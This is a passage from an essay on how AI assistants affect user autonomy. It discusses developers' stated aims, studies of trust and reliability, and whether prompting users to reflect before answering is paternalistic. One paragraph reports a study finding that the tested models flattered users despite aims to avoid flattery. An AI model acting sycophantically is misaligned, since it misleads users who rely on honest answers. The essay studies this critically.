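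OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, puts more weight on not steering people. It says the assistant should have no agenda of its own, avoid flattery, and help users reach their own decisions. The assistant should also express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does. That fits the checking rule well, because doubt about a drug should change people's plans in a way that doubt about a film's date rarely does.

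These documents describe intentions and provide no evidence about what happens to users. Researchers can test some of the aims by looking at a model's answers. Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy did this, and it suggests that developers had not met the aim of avoiding flattery, at least in the models tested. Marchal and colleagues propose scoring whether an agent politely challenges a false assumption in a user's question. But an assistant could pass every such test while its users ignored the challenges.

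Researchers can only find out whether users keep their autonomy by studying the users. This applies, for example, to Anthropic's requirement that trust should respond to reliability. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this and found that people's trust responded to reliability when they received feedback but not when they didn't. An assistant that behaves carefully may therefore not be enough to meet the requirement if users never learn which answers were wrong. Marchal and colleagues recommend long-term studies of users, but note that a loss of skill might take years to appear, by which time the technology would have changed.

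### Whether encouraging reflection is paternalistic

Suppose the man with the hotel booking asks whether he can cancel free of charge, and the assistant replies by asking what he thinks the policy is likely to be. He might fairly object that he wanted an answer rather than a lesson. He knows what the booking cost and how busy he is, and the developer doesn't. Under the checking rule, he should accept the answer without checking it if the assistant is accurate enough. A developer that makes him reflect anyway replaces his view of how he should form beliefs with its own. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users spent ten extra seconds a week on such prompts, they would lose about 3.3 million hours a week in total.

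Developers can't avoid influencing users by leaving friction out, because every design steers people somehow. An assistant that gives a single confident paragraph with the links folded away, for example, steers them away from checking. But this doesn't show that developers should add friction, and the choice of remedy also matters. Telling users that an answer is uncertain gives them information they can use or ignore, whereas withholding the answer until they have guessed takes away a choice they had.

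The objection is weaker when people have come to learn. GPT Tutor gave the Turkish students hints but no solutions, and few people would call that an insult to their autonomy, since a school is supposed to make its pupils do the work. An adult asking about a hotel, however, has not signed up to be taught. Anthropic's test, whether a person would on reflection endorse her reliance on the assistant, could explain the difference, but the assistant would often have to guess the answer.

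Openness also matters. If a public health agency secretly steered Dan towards true beliefs, he would be unable to object, but he could object to a visible prompt and switch it off. However, the ratings in Buçinca's experiment suggest that the people who most need the prompt may be the first to switch it off.

Users could avoid some of this by choosing for themselves when the assistant should make them think before it answers. Omar might set his to ask for his own guess first whenever he asks about medicines or large sums of money, and to answer everything else immediately. He would be following a rule he made when he had time to think, so nobody would be overruling him. But Jean, who has never wondered whether her assistant is any good, is unlikely to change the setting, and a developer that changed it for her would be deciding how she ought to think.
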